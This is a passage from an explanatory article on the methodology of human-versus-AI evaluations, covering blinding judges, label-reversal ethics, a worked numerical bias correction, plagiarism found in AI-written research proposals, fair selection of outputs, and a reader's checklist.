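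Reversing labels raises an ethical problem because it deceives participants. The Queneau experiment had approval from a university review board and the participants' informed consent, and little harm can come from believing that GPT-4 wrote a sonnet. Mislabeled medical advice is riskier because a participant might act on a chatbot's answer after reading that it came from a doctor. Evaluators can reduce the risk by using only answers that a clinician has checked, recruiting people who don't have the condition, and telling participants who wrote each answer before they leave. They also shouldn't put a living professional's name on work that person didn't produce. Consent forms can warn people that some details may be inaccurate until the end of the study, though the warning will make some participants doubt the labels.

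Evaluators who don't want to deceive judges can leave out the reversed labels and compare judges who see true labels with judges who see none. But if the judges without labels partly recognise the source, their ratings already include some of the bias, so the comparison will underestimate it.

### A correction with numbers

Suppose blinded judges choose the AI's work in 55% of pairs and correctly identify it in 70%. pA is then 0.7 and pH is 0.3, so pA − pH is 0.4. Suppose also that true labels lower the AI's win rate by 7.5 percentage points, as they did in the Queneau experiment.

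If a guess acts like a label, the AI loses 7.5 points in the 70% of cases where the judge guesses right. In the other 30%, the judge has in effect seen reversed labels, and the AI gains 7.5 points. The net loss is

0.7 × 7.5 − 0.3 × 7.5 = 3 points

so the AI would have won about 58% of the time under perfect blinding.

The calculation relies on three main assumptions: that a wrong guess helps the AI as much as a right guess hurts it (linearity), that guesses act like labels, and that judges' opinions of the work didn't cause their guesses. It also uses the 7.5-point figure from other readers, and assumes that those readers' unlabelled group was well blinded. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

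| Change | AI's win rate under perfect blinding |
|---|---|
| None | 58.0% |
| Wrong guesses don't help the AI | 60.3% |
| Judges are only 70% sure of each guess | 56.2% |
| Judges' preferences caused all their guesses | 55.0% |
| The 7.5-point loss was measured against these same judges | 60.0% |
| True labels cost the AI 16 points | 61.4% |

If judges are only 70% sure of their guesses, they assign an average probability of 0.58 that AI made the AI's pieces and 0.42 that it made the human ones. The difference is 0.16 instead of 0.4, so the correction shrinks to 1.2 points.

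If preferences caused the guesses, there is nothing to correct. Judges can guess right 70% of the time without recognising the AI's work, even if they prefer it less often than that, because they can differ in what they prefer and in what they assume about the AI. Suppose half of them prefer the AI's work 75% of the time and assume that the better piece is the AI's. The other half prefer it 35% of the time and assume that the better piece is human. The first half guess right 75% of the time and the second half 65%, so together they choose the AI's work 55% of the time and guess right 70% of the time. If all of them had assumed that the better piece was the AI's, they would have guessed right only 55% of the time.

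In the fifth row, the evaluators compared true labels with their own unlabelled judges, who were already applying 40% of the bias. The 7.5-point difference is therefore only the remaining 60% of the effect, so the full effect is 12.5 points and the correction is 5 points. In the last row, true labels lowered the AI's result by 16 points among the online workers who compared rephrased texts.

Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. The 7.5-point loss has a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way, which alone means the corrected result could be anywhere from 56% to 60%.

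An honest report would therefore give the measured 55%, the corrected 58%, and a range of roughly 55% to 61%, which doesn't include sampling error in the 55%. The AI is ahead throughout that range. If the measured win rate had been 48%, the same changes would give a range of 48% to 54%, and the evaluators couldn't say who was ahead. If the side experiment showed that these judges favoured AI, the correction would lower the win rate instead of raising it.

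Szigeti and colleagues offer a method that doesn't need a side experiment. Applied to AI work, it would sort the scores into four groups by the true source and the judge's guess. A computer would then draw new samples in which exactly half the guesses are right, and calculate the AI's lead in those samples. Szigeti and colleagues tested the method on simulated drug trials with a true benefit of 3 points, in which patients guessed their treatment correctly 70% of the time. The usual analysis estimated the benefit at 5.69 points, and the corrected one at 3.04. When the simulated drug had no effect, the usual analysis found a significant benefit in 78% of trials and the corrected one in 3%.

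However, the simulated patients guessed from side effects, as the method requires. Szigeti and colleagues warn that the correction can hide a real benefit if patients guess right because the drug has helped them, and that it is less reliable in small samples. Judges of writing often seem to infer the source from the quality, so it is safer to base a correction on a side experiment that assigns the labels at random.

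### When judges should know the source

Blinding is the wrong choice for a test of real use if real users will know the source. It is also wrong for work whose value depends partly on who made it, such as a memoir or a letter of condolence.

Deciding whether to blind judges is harder when they are searching for faults typical of AI. Gupta and Pruthi gave 13 experts a total of 50 AI-written research documents and told them to presume plagiarism and look for the originals. The experts found that 12 of the documents (24%) copied or borrowed heavily from existing work, and the original authors confirmed it. The 12 included two of the four AI proposals that the earlier study had published as examples. Blinded reviewers had given one of these, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", an average overall score of 6 out of 10, just good enough for a major conference. Its method matched a published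 paper's step by step, under different names.

People told to find plagiarism will also see it where there is none. In four cases, the earlier papers' authors lowered the experts' similarity score by at least two points on a five-point scale. The published 24% already accounts for this. A good way to use suspicious judges is to let them search and then have someone else check what they find, as was done here.

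But the experts didn't need to know that AI had written the documents in order to search them for copying. Evaluators could give blinded judges a mix of AI and human work and tell them to presume plagiarism in all of it. The judges would find the same faults, and the comparison would be fair. Naming the source makes more sense when the aim is only to find as many of one system's faults as possible.

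### Apply the same checks to the human work

All 50 documents in the plagiarism study were written by AI, so nobody knows what the experts would have found in 50 human proposals. The 24% figure is worrying, but it doesn't show that AI copies more than people do.

The human participants in a comparison also have to represent the people the claim is about. McCaslin and colleagues want companies to report how many people took part, their qualifications and how the company recruited them. Participants' effort matters too. The 49 researchers who wrote proposals were capable, but they submitted fairly ordinary ideas. Thirty-seven thought of their idea after joining the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their own past ideas.

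The AI system, by contrast, produced 4,000 short ideas on each topic. Si and colleagues removed near-duplicates, which left about 200, and used an automatic ranking to choose the best. It's fair to let a machine use its speed, but the comparison is then between the AI's selected ideas and a typical idea from each researcher. In a tougher test, each researcher would come up with several ideas and submit the best.

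Who selected the AI's proposals also affected their scores. They averaged 4.85 overall when the automatic system picked them and 5.34 when the first author did, compared with 4.68 for the human proposals. Only the proposals the first author picked scored significantly higher than the human ones, and that difference fell just short of significance when the analysis treated each proposal, rather than each review, as one data point. Any claim about what AI can do alone should treat AI output selected by a person as joint work.

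Finally, evaluators have to make sure that the work labeled as human was written by people. If the AI's true lead is 0.6 points, but a third of the "human" writers secretly submit work by an equally good AI system, the measured lead will be only 0.4 points. After paying the writers, evaluators can ask whether they used AI, since nobody would then lose money by admitting it. They can also have the writers work where someone can see their screens.

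### A checklist for readers

Someone reading a claim that AI matches or beats people can ask:

- Did the judges see what the claim is about, or only a description or sample of it?
- Does the claim concern the work itself or how people respond to it, and did the judges know the source accordingly?
- What did the evaluators tell the judges about AI, and did any judge have a stake in the result?
- Did anyone edit the work, and did someone who didn't know the sources check the edits?
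- Did the judges guess the source after scoring? If so, how often were their definite guesses right?
- Would the AI still match or beat people if these judges were as biased as those in the label experiments?
- How many attempts did each side have, and who chose which ones to submit?
- Who were the people, how hard did they try, and could they have used AI?
- How did the evaluators count ties?
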